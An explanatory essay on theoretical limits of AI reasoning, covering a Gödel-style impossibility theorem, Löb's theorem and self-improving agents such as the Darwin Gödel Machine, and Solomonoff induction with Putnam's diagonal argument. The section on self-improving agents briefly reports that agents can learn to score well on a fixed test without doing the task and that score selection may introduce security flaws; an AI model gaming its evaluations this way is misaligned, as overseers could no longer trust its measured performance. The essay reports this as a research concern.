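The theorem states that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. An earlier draft used "safe" for accurate and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for human-level. The mathematics is the same, but that wording makes the result sound much broader, as if safe general AI were impossible.

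The main proof concerns the task of telling whether a program is "well-behaved", which means that it finishes on every input. Call the system A. The proof builds a program named Gödel_program, which takes two inputs. One is a program P. The other is a trace T, supposedly a complete record of A's run when its task was to judge P. Gödel_program works like this:

1. Check whether T is a genuine record of A judging P. If it isn't, return 0.
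2. If T is genuine but doesn't end with the answer "well-behaved", return 0.
3. If T does end with "well-behaved", check that P accepts inputs of this kind, then run P on the pair (P, T). Return whatever P returns, with the word "Not" in front.

If A is accurate, Gödel_program always finishes. Checking a finished record takes finite time, so the first two steps always finish. Step 3 runs P only if A has classified P as well-behaved, and since A is accurate, P will finish.

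Now suppose A could output "well-behaved" for Gödel_program itself. That run of A would have a genuine trace. If Gödel_program were given its own text and this trace as inputs, then in step 3 it would have to run itself on the same inputs and put "Not" in front of the result. This run can't produce a result, because the result would have to equal itself with "Not" in front. Gödel_program would instead call itself forever, so it would not be well-behaved, and A's output would be false.

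So an accurate A can't answer "well-behaved". It can't answer "not well-behaved" either, because that is false. It has to abstain. (The paper states the lemma about A's answer without requiring accuracy, which is a slip. An inaccurate A can give the answer and simply be wrong.)

The program reads traces because A might never finish. A simpler program that ran A directly, then looped for ever if the answer was "well-behaved" and stopped otherwise, would get stuck in that case. Traces also work for systems that make random choices, because if A had even a tiny chance of answering "well-behaved", there would be a genuine trace in which it did.

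A person who assumes A is accurate can follow the argument and conclude that Gödel_program is well-behaved. By the paper's definition this is a provably correct solution, so A isn't human-level. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to the properties Rice's theorem covers and to whether a program ever enters a state on a list of harmful states. They do this with much the same program as r above, and they have to assume that A always finishes and does nothing harmful itself.

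### Time limits and probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For a fixed number of steps T, they build a program that uses A to judge whether the program itself will stop within T steps. If A's answer is "does not halt in the given time limit", the program stops at once. Otherwise it loops forever.

The program stops only after A answers that it won't stop within T steps, so if A is accurate, the program can't stop within T steps. The program needs a small fixed number of steps, c, to read the answer and stop. If A gave that answer with at least c steps left, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. So if A has no more than T − c steps, it has to answer "don't know". Someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time, however large T is. If T is a billion billion and A runs on a machine that does a billion steps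 a second, A needs about 32 years to give the same answer.

The limit here is on shortcuts, not on what is computable, since a program can always find out whether another stops within T steps by running it for T steps. The paper restates the problem as a search for a route through a network of about T points, where each point is a state of the program. A needs nearly T steps to establish that no route leads to the finish, even though a short proof of this exists. Again, this is one specially built network, and A might have a shortcut for every network that anyone cares about.

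The result also has a version for systems that are uncertain but calibrated. Here A makes random choices, and p is the probability that it answers "halts" about a given program. Calibration requires that, if p is above zero, the program's actual probability of halting lies within 0.25 of p. The proof uses a program that runs A on the program itself many times and compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads.

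| Probability p that A answers "halts" | What the program does | Is p within 0.25 of the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Loops for ever, with probability at least 0.99 | No |
| Exactly 0.5 | Rarely finishes the comparison, so it halts with probability at most 0.1 | No |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Halts, with probability at least 0.99 | No |
| 0 | Halts, with probability at least 0.99 | The condition doesn't apply |

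If A is calibrated, it must therefore never answer "halts", even though the program almost certainly halts. The theorem as stated also requires A to abstain every time, but the proof doesn't establish that. Under the same definition, A could answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time and still be calibrated.

This definition of calibration is also much stricter than the usual one, because A has to be nearly right about every program. In the usual sense, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and one unusual day makes little difference. Similarly, a model whose ratings of its own confidence are accurate on average can fail on this program and still be calibrated in the usual sense.

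### Who is allowed to trust whom

The person who outdoes A has no special insight into Gödel_program. They work out that Gödel_program is well-behaved if A is accurate, which A could do too, and then assume that A is accurate.

A can't use that second premise. If it did, it would announce that Gödel_program is well-behaved, which would make Gödel_program run for ever. The announcement would then be false, and so would the premise that A is accurate. Anyone else can assume that A is accurate without affecting whether it is.

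The same argument applies to a person in A's place. Suppose Vera is a software expert who never makes a false claim, and her colleague Tom trusts her completely. An engineer builds a box that sends Vera the question "Will this box ever switch itself off?" If she answers "yes" within an hour, the box stays on forever. If she answers anything else, or nothing, it switches off when the hour is up. Either "yes" or "no" would be false, so Vera abstains, and Tom correctly predicts that the box will switch off. By the paper's definitions, Vera doesn't reason at human level. The argument works whether or not Vera's mind is a program, because the box asks her directly.

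Vera may well realise, as she stays silent, that the box is about to switch off, but she can't tell the box. Similarly, A could write the right conclusion in a private notepad that Gödel_program doesn't read. The notepad wouldn't help A with a new program that did read it.

A second AI, B, could take Tom's place if it were a copy of A with the added axiom that A is accurate. If A is accurate, that axiom is true, and B can follow the proof and correctly answer that Gödel_program is well-behaved. B can't settle the version of Gödel_program that targets B, but a person or a third AI that trusts B can. So the theorem distinguishes a system from any other person or AI that trusts it, and humans are in the second group only because the definitions put them there.

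Tom also has to assume that Vera is *never* wrong, because a single exception could be the case in front of him. Testing can show that a system is rarely wrong, but that isn't enough for the proof. Today's language models make obvious mistakes, so nobody has grounds to trust them that far. A proof checker is a much better candidate, and for proof checkers the theorem comes close to Gödel's.

Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from Lucas's and Penrose's arguments and write that they don't aim to show that humans are strictly better reasoners than AI. They acknowledge that human reasoning is error-prone and limited in resources, and they say that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Retraining A to handle its own Gödel_program gives a new system with a new Gödel_program.

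They also speculate that programs which call the AI judging them may not be so far-fetched once AI is general-purpose. That seems right, since a model that reviews code will sometimes review code that calls the same model. This causes trouble only if the code also does the opposite of what the review concludes. A programmer worried about endless loops can add a time limit, and then nobody needs to trust the model to know that the code will stop.

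### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem (1955), which Chalmers adapted in his reply to Penrose, shows why nobody can simply give A the missing premise. The theorem applies to any formal system F that is subject to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For any statement S, if F proves "if F proves S, then S is true", then F proves S.

By Löb's theorem, F can prove "if F can prove Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if F can prove the conjecture itself. The same holds for every other statement F can express, though one might expect any sensible system to prove such implications whether or not it can prove the statements themselves.

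The proof uses the second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves S, then S is true".
2. Let F* be F with "S is false" added as an axiom. F* can reason backwards from its new axiom: S is false, so F doesn't prove S.
3. If F doesn't prove S, adding "S is false" to F can't lead to a contradiction. F* can carry out this reasoning, so F* proves that F* is consistent.
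4. Only an inconsistent system can do that. So F* is inconsistent, which means that "S is false" contradicts F. Therefore F proves S.

A system that assumes its own soundness is inconsistent. For every statement S, its axioms include "if this system proves S, then S is true". When S is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem implies that the system proves 0 = 1.

Adding "F is sound" to F is harmless if F is sound, because the new axiom is about F, not the enlarged system. B's trust in A works the same way. Problems arise when a system contains a guarantee of its own soundness.

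Two systems can't avoid this limit by each assuming that the other is right. Suppose A has the axiom that whatever B proves is true, and B has the axiom that whatever A proves is true. A can check that B proves "whatever A proves is true", because that is one of B's axioms. Since A accepts whatever B proves, A also proves that whatever A proves is true, which makes A inconsistent. People can trust each other without this problem, presumably because neither assumes the other is infallible.

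Löb's theorem does not forbid a system from having ordinary confidence in its own conclusions. A system can believe that it is right 99% of the time, so that its having concluded S makes S likely but not certain. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, given enough time, treats its own later probabilities as reliable, without contradiction.

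### A machine that rewrites itself after a proof

Löb's theorem matters for AI mainly because of self-improvement. Suppose an agent acts only if F proves the action safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent can prove that the successor will act only on a proof of safety in F. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it also needs to prove that if F proves an action safe, the action is safe. F can prove this only for actions it already proves safe, and the successor will face situations that nobody has foreseen. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this inability to trust a successor with the same axioms the "Löbian obstacle".

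The agent could build a successor with weaker axioms, since a strong system can often prove a weaker one sound. But then each generation would reason from weaker axioms than the last. An outside engineer who already believes that F is sound has an easier task, because they need to check only that the successor follows the rule.

The best-known design for self-improvement by proof is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts, one that deals with the world and one that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function to maximise. A typical one is the expected total of all future rewards:

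u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at the present step and T is the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current program. If it finds both, the machine switches. The new code may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching, so it switches only if it has proved that switching now beats waiting for something better. Schmidhuber concludes that every such change is globally optimal, given the axioms. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the design and also gives a relaxed version in which the new code only has to be at least as good as the old code.

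Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, his Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove to be one. With limited power, it must ignore any improvement whose proof it can't find in time. The machine can also run into the Löbian obstacle when it compares switching to new code with waiting, because it has to reason about the value of its own later proofs.

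A machine that rewrites itself is still bound by Turing's limits, because the whole process, rewrites included, is one computation. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes this point and distinguishes proving that a change is an improvement from gaining the ability to decide something the machine could not decide before.

Engineers rarely prove that a change to a car or a program will be beneficial. They try it and keep it if it seems to work. This undercuts Schmidhuber's argument that Gödel's restrictions on proof shouldn't worry us because, if there is no proof that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either".

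### Tests in place of proofs

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, but several groups have built systems that rewrite themselves without first proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice. For example, whether an extra tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the agent's underlying model was trained.

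The system starts with one agent, a language model plus a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower.

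After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, which involve fixing problems in real software. The first agent had solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools, and had started making several attempts at a task and using a model to pick the best. The improvements also carried over to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19.0% and the improved one 59.5%.

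The line of agents that led to the winner twice included a version that scored worse than its parent. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded those versions. Progress was slower without the archive, and also when the agents could not modify their own code.

Later systems changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to develop based on how well its descendants do. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley version ran 2.38 to 6.86 times faster than the Darwin version, and its estimates of an agent's promise had a correlation of 0.778 with the measured success of the agent's descendants, compared with 0.285 for the Darwin version. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that lets an agent compare several of its own attempts, or its failure with another agent's attempt at the same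 task, before it edits itself.

| System | Underlying model | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | o3-mini | Polyglot, full | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
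| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, subset | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, subset | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The Huxley and Mendel figures come from Liu and colleagues, who gave both systems the same starting agent and the same number of test runs. The Darwin figures come from runs with other models, so they aren't comparable. Mendel's five-point lead over Huxley on SWE-bench is a difference of three tasks out of 60. Its lead on Polyglot is much harder to attribute to chance.

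These scores are on the kind of task that the systems were searching over, and improvements don't always carry over to other tasks. On a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, the agent that the Huxley version developed on Polyglot scored 13.3%, slightly below the first agent's 16.7%, while Mendel's scored 26.7%. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, chose agents on one set of tasks and scored them on another. Across two models and two tests, their own method gained 4.3 to 7.8 points over the starting agent, and the Huxley method of choosing agents gained 3.7 to 6.6. These gains are smaller than most in the table, though the models and starting agents were also different.

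A rising score is also weak evidence about any single change, whereas a Gödel machine would have a proof for each one. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that the gains these systems report at the end of a run don't show whether a given edit addressed the failure that prompted it. Liu and colleagues warn that an edit may not be correct, general or maintainable.

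So far the self-improvement is also partial. In the Darwin version, the language model, the rules for picking agents and the method of generating proposals all stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the method of generating proposals editable. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that a fixed test is a weakness, because agents can reach its ceiling or learn to score well without doing the task properly. Its evaluators also evolve, but each new one has to pass a check that is again outside the self-improvement loop, against known correct answers that the evaluators can't influence.

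Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They warn that selecting for test scores alone could introduce security flaws, and that anything the test doesn't measure could get worse over the generations. Requiring proofs wouldn't remove this danger. A Gödel machine proves that a change raises the utility its designers specified, given their assumptions about the world. If the specified utility or the assumptions are wrong, a provably beneficial change could still do harm.

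## Solomonoff induction and why no program can carry it out

Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine use past test scores to guess which changes will work in future. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor for making such guesses. He reduced every prediction problem of this kind to finding the probability that the next bit in a string of 0s and 1s is 1. Text, share prices and weather records all fit this form once they are coded as bits. Legg wrote in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that one could well consider the problem of prediction solved, except that Solomonoff's method is uncomputable.

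### Programs that vote on the next bit

Solomonoff's predictor uses every program whose output begins with the data so far. A program n bits long has a weight of 2^-n, so a 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program weighs half as much. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that output 1 next.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only three programs fit them. (The lengths here are invented, and the real predictor has infinitely many programs to weigh.)

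| What the program prints | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 over and over | 10 bits | 8/8,192 | 0 |
| 010101, then only 0s | 12 bits | 2/8,192 | 0 |
| 010101, then only 1s | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 1 |

The programs that continue with 0 have ten elevenths of the weight, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of about 91%. If a 0 arrives, the third program drops out, and the predictor then gives an 80% probability that a 1 comes next. If a 1 arrives instead, only the third program is left.

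In symbols, where x is the data so far and x1 is the same data followed by a 1:

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over every program p whose output begins with x

P(next bit is 1) = M(x1) / M(x)

The sum leaves out programs that merely add unused bits to one already on the list. A program's weight is the chance that random bits begin with that program, which is 1 in 1,024 for a ten-bit program. M(x) is therefore the chance that a computer fed random bits as its program prints something beginning with x. Solomonoff uses this as his definition in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*.

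Real data are noisy, and a program can deal with noise by storing it. Take 1,000 bits, of which 700 are 0s in no particular order. A program that prints them could consist of a rule for decoding data in which 70% of the bits are 0s, perhaps 20 bits long, followed by the compressed data, which takes about 881 bits, for a total of about 901 bits. A program that treats the data as fair coin tosses might need a rule of only 5 bits, but it has to store all 1,000 bits. It is 104 bits longer, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^104.

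Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability* (2009) therefore also describes the predictor as a mixture of prediction methods. A method that takes |R| bits to describe and gave the data so far a probability of S has a weight of 2^−|R| × S. Simpler methods start with more weight, and methods that predict better keep more of their starting weight.

### Never far behind any rival

The case for this mixture rests on a short proof, which Sterkenburg (2026) gives in a general form in *Solomonoff Induction*. The proof compares the mixture with any single method in it, here called a rival.

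1. If a predictor gave probability q to the bit that then arrived, it loses −log₂ q bits. Even odds cost 1 bit, one chance in eight costs 3 bits, and certainty costs nothing if it is right.
2. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities. The product of a predictor's successive probabilities is the probability it gives to the whole sequence x, so its total loss is −log₂ P(x).
3. The mixture's probability for x is a sum of terms wᵢPᵢ(x), where wᵢ is the starting weight of rival i. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term: P(x) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x).
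4. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives the result: the mixture's total loss is at most the rival's total loss plus −log₂ wᵢ.

Suppose a 100-bit program generates the data. That program predicts every bit with certainty, so its loss is zero, and its weight is 2^−100. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most 100 bits, however long the data are. Each time the mixture gives the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, its loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times, though the proof doesn't establish when.

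If the source is random, no predictor can be certain, so it makes sense to compare a predictor's probabilities with the true ones. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of the squared differences between his predictor's probabilities and the true ones is at most about 0.35k, where k is the number of bits needed to describe the source. For a 100-bit source, that is about 35, so on average no more than about 3,500 predictions will be off by 0.1 or more, however long the data continue.

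Steps 1 to 4 work for any collection of rivals and any positive weights. A program that mixes 1,000 weather forecasters with equal weights will never fall more than 10 bits behind the best of them, and an ordinary laptop can run it. The proof doesn't use the fact that shorter programs get more weight, so Sterkenburg doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple explanations. Infinitely many weights can't add up to one unless most of them are tiny, so some programs must get more weight than others, but the proof doesn't require the tiny weights to go to the complicated programs.

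The loss bound holds even if no program generates the data. If the bits came from an uncomputable physical process, the mixture's loss would still exceed that of any given prediction program by at most a fixed amount. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the claim in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, a long defence of Solomonoff's approach, that computable processes include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". Sterkenburg finds that claim hard to assess because it is about the whole of nature. The guarantee is most convincing as a comparison between prediction methods, not as a claim about the world.

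### Putnam's argument against a universal learner

To calculate M(x), we would have to find every program whose output begins with x. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the halting problem prevents this, because we can't always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually output x. Solomonoff gives the example of a loop that starts with a whole number and, while the number is above 4, halves it if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 27, the loop stops after 109 steps. When he wrote, it was known to stop for every starting number up to more than 60 million, but nobody knew whether it always does.

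Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument of 1963 rules out any computable method that predicts as well as Solomonoff induction, even one that doesn't search through programs. The argument starts with an arbitrary computable predictor, assumed to give its probabilities as exact fractions.

1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the first bit is 1. If the answer is more than one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
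2. Show the predictor the bits written so far, ask about the next one, and apply the same rule.
3. Continue without end. Since the predictor is a program, a slightly longer program can do all of this, so the sequence is computable.
4. The predictor never gives the true next bit more than even odds. It does no better than guessing, for ever, on a sequence that a program can predict perfectly.

Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating a probability from past cases, shows how simple the defeating sequence can be. After n bits, the rule gives the next bit a probability of (ones + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Solomonoff derives it as a mixture of all possible biased coins, so it is a simpler predictor of the same kind as his own.

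| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit written | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

A trivial program can predict the sequence 101010 and so on. After 1,000 bits of it, Laplace's rule has lost about 1,005 bits, slightly more than guessing fifty-fifty every time would lose. The rule only counts the 1s so far, so it cannot use the pattern in their order.

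We can repair this case by mixing Laplace's rule half and half with a program that predicts 101010. The new predictor loses one bit in total on that sequence. But it gives the first bit a 75% chance of being 1, so the construction now writes 0, which eliminates the alternating program. The new sequence is 01101010, which returns to 101010 after the first two bits. Each patched predictor has a defeating sequence of its own, just as a formal system that gains an unprovable sentence as an axiom has a new unprovable sentence.

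Putnam's argument also proves that Solomonoff's predictor isn't computable. If it were, a program of some length L would generate the sequence that defeats it. The loss bound allows the predictor to give the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most L times, but the sequence is built so that this happens at every bit, which is a contradiction. Solomonoff accepted this, and he called his method's uncomputability a desirable feature because no computable method can learn every computable pattern.

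Putnam was criticising the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. If such a formula existed, Putnam wrote, then "science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". Carnap didn't think his methods had to find every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a law that the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are all red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. His reply is fair for primes, but anyone would expect a learner to notice the pattern 101010.

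Putnam believed that scientists have a better method, which is to accept the first hypothesis anyone has proposed that fits the data so far. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, this method eventually settles on it permanently. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), shows that the method's advantage depends entirely on the condition about proposals. If a program supplies the hypotheses, the diagonal argument applies to the method and the program together. If human inventiveness supplies them, Carnap's method can use them too. People are also easy to defeat in practice, because anyone who hears your prediction can do the opposite. Whether a program could generate the resulting sequence depends on whether a program could reproduce your predictions, which is again the question of mechanism.

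### Approaching the answer from below

Solomonoff first described his predictor in 1960, but even his 1964 paper wasn't fully rigorous. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous around 1970. Levin's framework avoids Putnam's argument because the construction above needs a definite answer from the predictor at every step, and Levin allowed functions that never give one.

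His functions have values that a program can approach from below. The program prints estimates that never decrease and get as close as we like to the true value, but it doesn't indicate when they are close. M is such a function. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^−|p| to a running total whenever the output of some program p reaches x. To do this, we run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on. The total rises towards M(x). If it doesn't change for a year, we can't tell whether we have finished or a slow program is about to add to it.

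This larger class has a best member, M, but the class of computable predictors has none. For every function ν in the larger class, there is a constant c above zero such that M(x) is at least c × ν(x) for every x. This is the inequality in step 3 of the loss proof, so M's total loss exceeds ν's by at most a fixed number of bits. M itself belongs to the class. Mathematicians had already enlarged a class in the same way for ordinary programs. No program can list all and only the programs that always finish, but a program can easily list all programs, including those that run for ever.

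The drawback is that the probabilities of 0 and 1 after x can add up to less than one. Some programs print x and then run for ever without printing anything more, so they count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). We can't simply delete these programs, because identifying them means solving the halting problem. Solomonoff instead scaled the two probabilities up so that they add to one, and the loss bound still holds. Leike and Hutter studied the values we get by removing every program whose output is finite. For at least some choices of machine, no program can produce estimates that converge to these values, even if the estimates may go both up and down.

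### Why the predictions are harder than M

A prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), so it can go up or down during the search even though the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) never fall. Suppose the search has found programs with a total weight of 0.03 that continue with 1 and 0.01 that continue with 0, so the estimated probability of a 1 is 75%. If it then finds another 0.02 for 0, the estimate falls to 50%. Finding another 0.06 for 1 then brings it back to 75%.

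Leike and Hutter proved that no program, however clever, can approach the predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof, using another diagonal argument.

1. Suppose that a program could approach the predictions from below. Then if the probability of a 1 was above one half, some estimate would eventually pass one half. Since estimates never go down, we would then be certain.
2. Write a program that looks for a run of 1s after which the predictor gives more than one half to yet another 1. It checks all lengths of run in parallel. It will succeed, because a short program prints 1s for ever and the predictor eventually learns that pattern.
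3. The program prints that run of 1s and then a 0. It looks for another run that would have the same effect after the bits printed so far, prints it and adds another 0, and so on without end.
4. Some program of length L prints this sequence, so the predictor can give the true bit less than even odds at most L times. But it does so at every 0, and there are infinitely many of them.

The predictions are still computable in the limit. A program can print estimates that eventually settle on the right value, though they may go up or down on the way. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that we can stop at any time for a provisional answer. The answer is close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but we don't know whether it has. The trial-and-error procedure that answers "runs for ever" until a program halts works in the same way.

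Someone who has to act on a prediction can't wait for the limit, so, as Sterkenburg points out, they need a rule for when to stop the search. If a program can follow the rule, the search and the rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument shows how to construct a sequence on which it fails. If no program can follow the rule, being able to approach the predictions by computer is of no use.

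Widening the class of acceptable methods again, to include every method that is computable in the limit, doesn't help. No method in that class matches all the others, because Putnam's original argument still works with the aid of an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program halts. Sterkenburg notes that the same thing happens at each further level.

### The choice of machine

Program length depends on the programming language, or equivalently on the universal machine that runs the programs. As with Kolmogorov complexity, switching languages adds at most the length of a translator, which matters little for long data. If the translator takes 500 bits, the maximum loss on a pattern with a 100-bit program can rise from 100 bits to 600.

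For short data, the choice of language can determine the prediction. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a string of ten 0s. In Python, two short lines print 0s for ever, while a program that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s needs a counter and several more lines. A predictor that measures length in Python predicts another 0. But another language could have "ten 0s, then 1s for ever" as a single basic instruction and need a long program to print 0s for ever. That language is just as universal, and its predictor predicts a 1. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds that are "grue", meaning green if we have already seen them and otherwise blue.

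Solomonoff at first regarded this dependence as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine. He writes in his 2009 chapter that when he thought he had found one, he realised he had no use for it. A statistician chooses the language to give the predictor their existing knowledge, by assigning short names to ideas that have proved useful. He compares a doctor who diagnoses strictly by the book with one who also draws on years of experience with patients. He would rather defend the first in court, but he would rather be treated by the second. This is a good reason to let the choice of language vary, but it also means that the predictor's early guesses come partly from whoever chose the language.

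Defenders can add that the choice stops mattering in the long run. The reason, Neth explains, is that each of these predictors gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, their predictions converge as the data grow. There are sequences on which two such predictors never agree, but each gives those sequences a total probability of zero.

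### Is the ideal a gold standard?

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his ideal could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Nobody can calculate it exactly, but he argued that the same is true of the square root of 2 as a fraction, and nobody minds that. He admitted that we can work out how far an approximate square root is from the true one, whereas no program can give a useful limit on the error of an approximation to M. So he also compared the problem to planning a delivery route through hundreds of cities. A company may never know how far its best route is from the shortest possible one, but it can see which of two routes is shorter. Solomonoff held that we can likewise always tell which of two approximations to his ideal is better.

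That is true of M, because the approximation that has found more weight is closer, but individual predictions can move away from the right value as the search finds more programs. Solomonoff also proposed a practical test that doesn't need the ideal, which is to try the method on data it hasn't seen. Companies and scientists already judge forecasts this way.

Sterkenburg objects that the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor rules out no computable method. For any such method, someone could design a universal machine on which that method has a very short program and every other program takes a long time to start. A search with a suitable time limit would then find only that one program. On such a machine, Laplace's rule approximates the ideal, yet it still can't learn the pattern in 101010. Any computable approximation also lacks the property that made the ideal attractive, because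 no computable method learns every computable sequence. In his view, we are left with the advice to include as many hypotheses as we can, which hardly needs the theory.

Sterkenburg is right that the label "approximation" is uninformative by itself. But by steps 1 to 4, an approximation that mixes many programs will stay within a fixed number of bits of every program in the mixture, which is useful if the mixture contains programs worth matching. This guarantee comes from the general theory of mixtures and doesn't depend on the uncomputable ideal.

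Solomonoff proposes approximating the ideal by using whatever time is available to find a set of models with the greatest possible total weight. He scores each model by adding its length to the length of the data after the model has compressed them, and lower scores are better. This penalises both models too crude to fit the data and models so elaborate that they merely memorise the data. Related statistical methods, such as minimum description length, look for the single model with the best score.

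Searching through every program would take too long. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and a computer that does a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run them all for one step each. A faster search has to try some programs before others, and the theory has no rule for choosing which. Sterkenburg advises accepting that every usable method needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some patterns over others before any data comes in, and thinking hard about which bias to choose.

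### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that the two usual defences of Solomonoff's predictor can't be used together, because computable approximations to it needn't converge. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that predictors based on different machines converge, and they answer the objection that nobody can run these predictors by saying that computable approximations exist.

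Convergence depends on the predictors agreeing about which events have probability zero. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, the one that defeats it. Two approximations may have different defeating sequences, so one may rule out a sequence that the other allows. For example, if ties are broken towards 0, an endless string of 0s defeats a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal chances. A second predictor gives probability 1 to every bit being 0. On that string, the first predictor will always give the next 0 a probability of 50%, while the second will always give it 100%.

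No sensible person would use either of these, and Neth shows only that nothing guarantees agreement between reasonable approximations, not that they will disagree for ever. A theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart makes the possibility of lasting disagreement more worrying. If one predictor allows something that another rules out, the first assigns positive probability to the same evidence driving them towards total disagreement.

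Defenders could allow only approximations that rule out the same things. Those approximations would converge, but they would all have excluded some computable patterns before any data arrived, which Solomonoff designed his predictor to avoid.

A defender might also say that the uncomputable predictor represents their real opinions and that the approximation is only a tool for working them out, much as someone can believe in the exact value of π and use 3.14. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma. But he doubts that any physical agent, whether a person or an AI, can hold opinions that no program could calculate, since whatever it does presumably depends on something computable. If he is right, two AI systems that approximate the ideal in different ways could see all the same data and never agree, and more data alone might not show which started from better assumptions.

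## Limits on what a learning system can learn

Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. In 2006 Legg found that every predictor fails on some sequence about as simple as the predictor itself, so even a good predictor can fail on sequences that are not extremely complicated.

### How complex a good predictor has to be

Legg's predictors output a definite next bit rather than a probability, and they have unlimited time and memory. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it, even if nobody can tell when it has stopped.

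Putnam's construction takes a computable predictor and builds a binary sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one predicted, so the predictor is always wrong. A program can print this sequence using a copy of the predictor and c bits of extra instructions, where c is fixed. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most c bits more than the predictor's.

Now suppose that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n.

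1. It fails on its own defeating sequence, so that sequence's complexity must be greater than n.
2. The sequence's complexity is at most the predictor's plus c.
3. So the predictor's complexity is greater than n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long. Legg concluded that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist". The formula for the Solomonoff predictor fits on one line, but no program can compute it.

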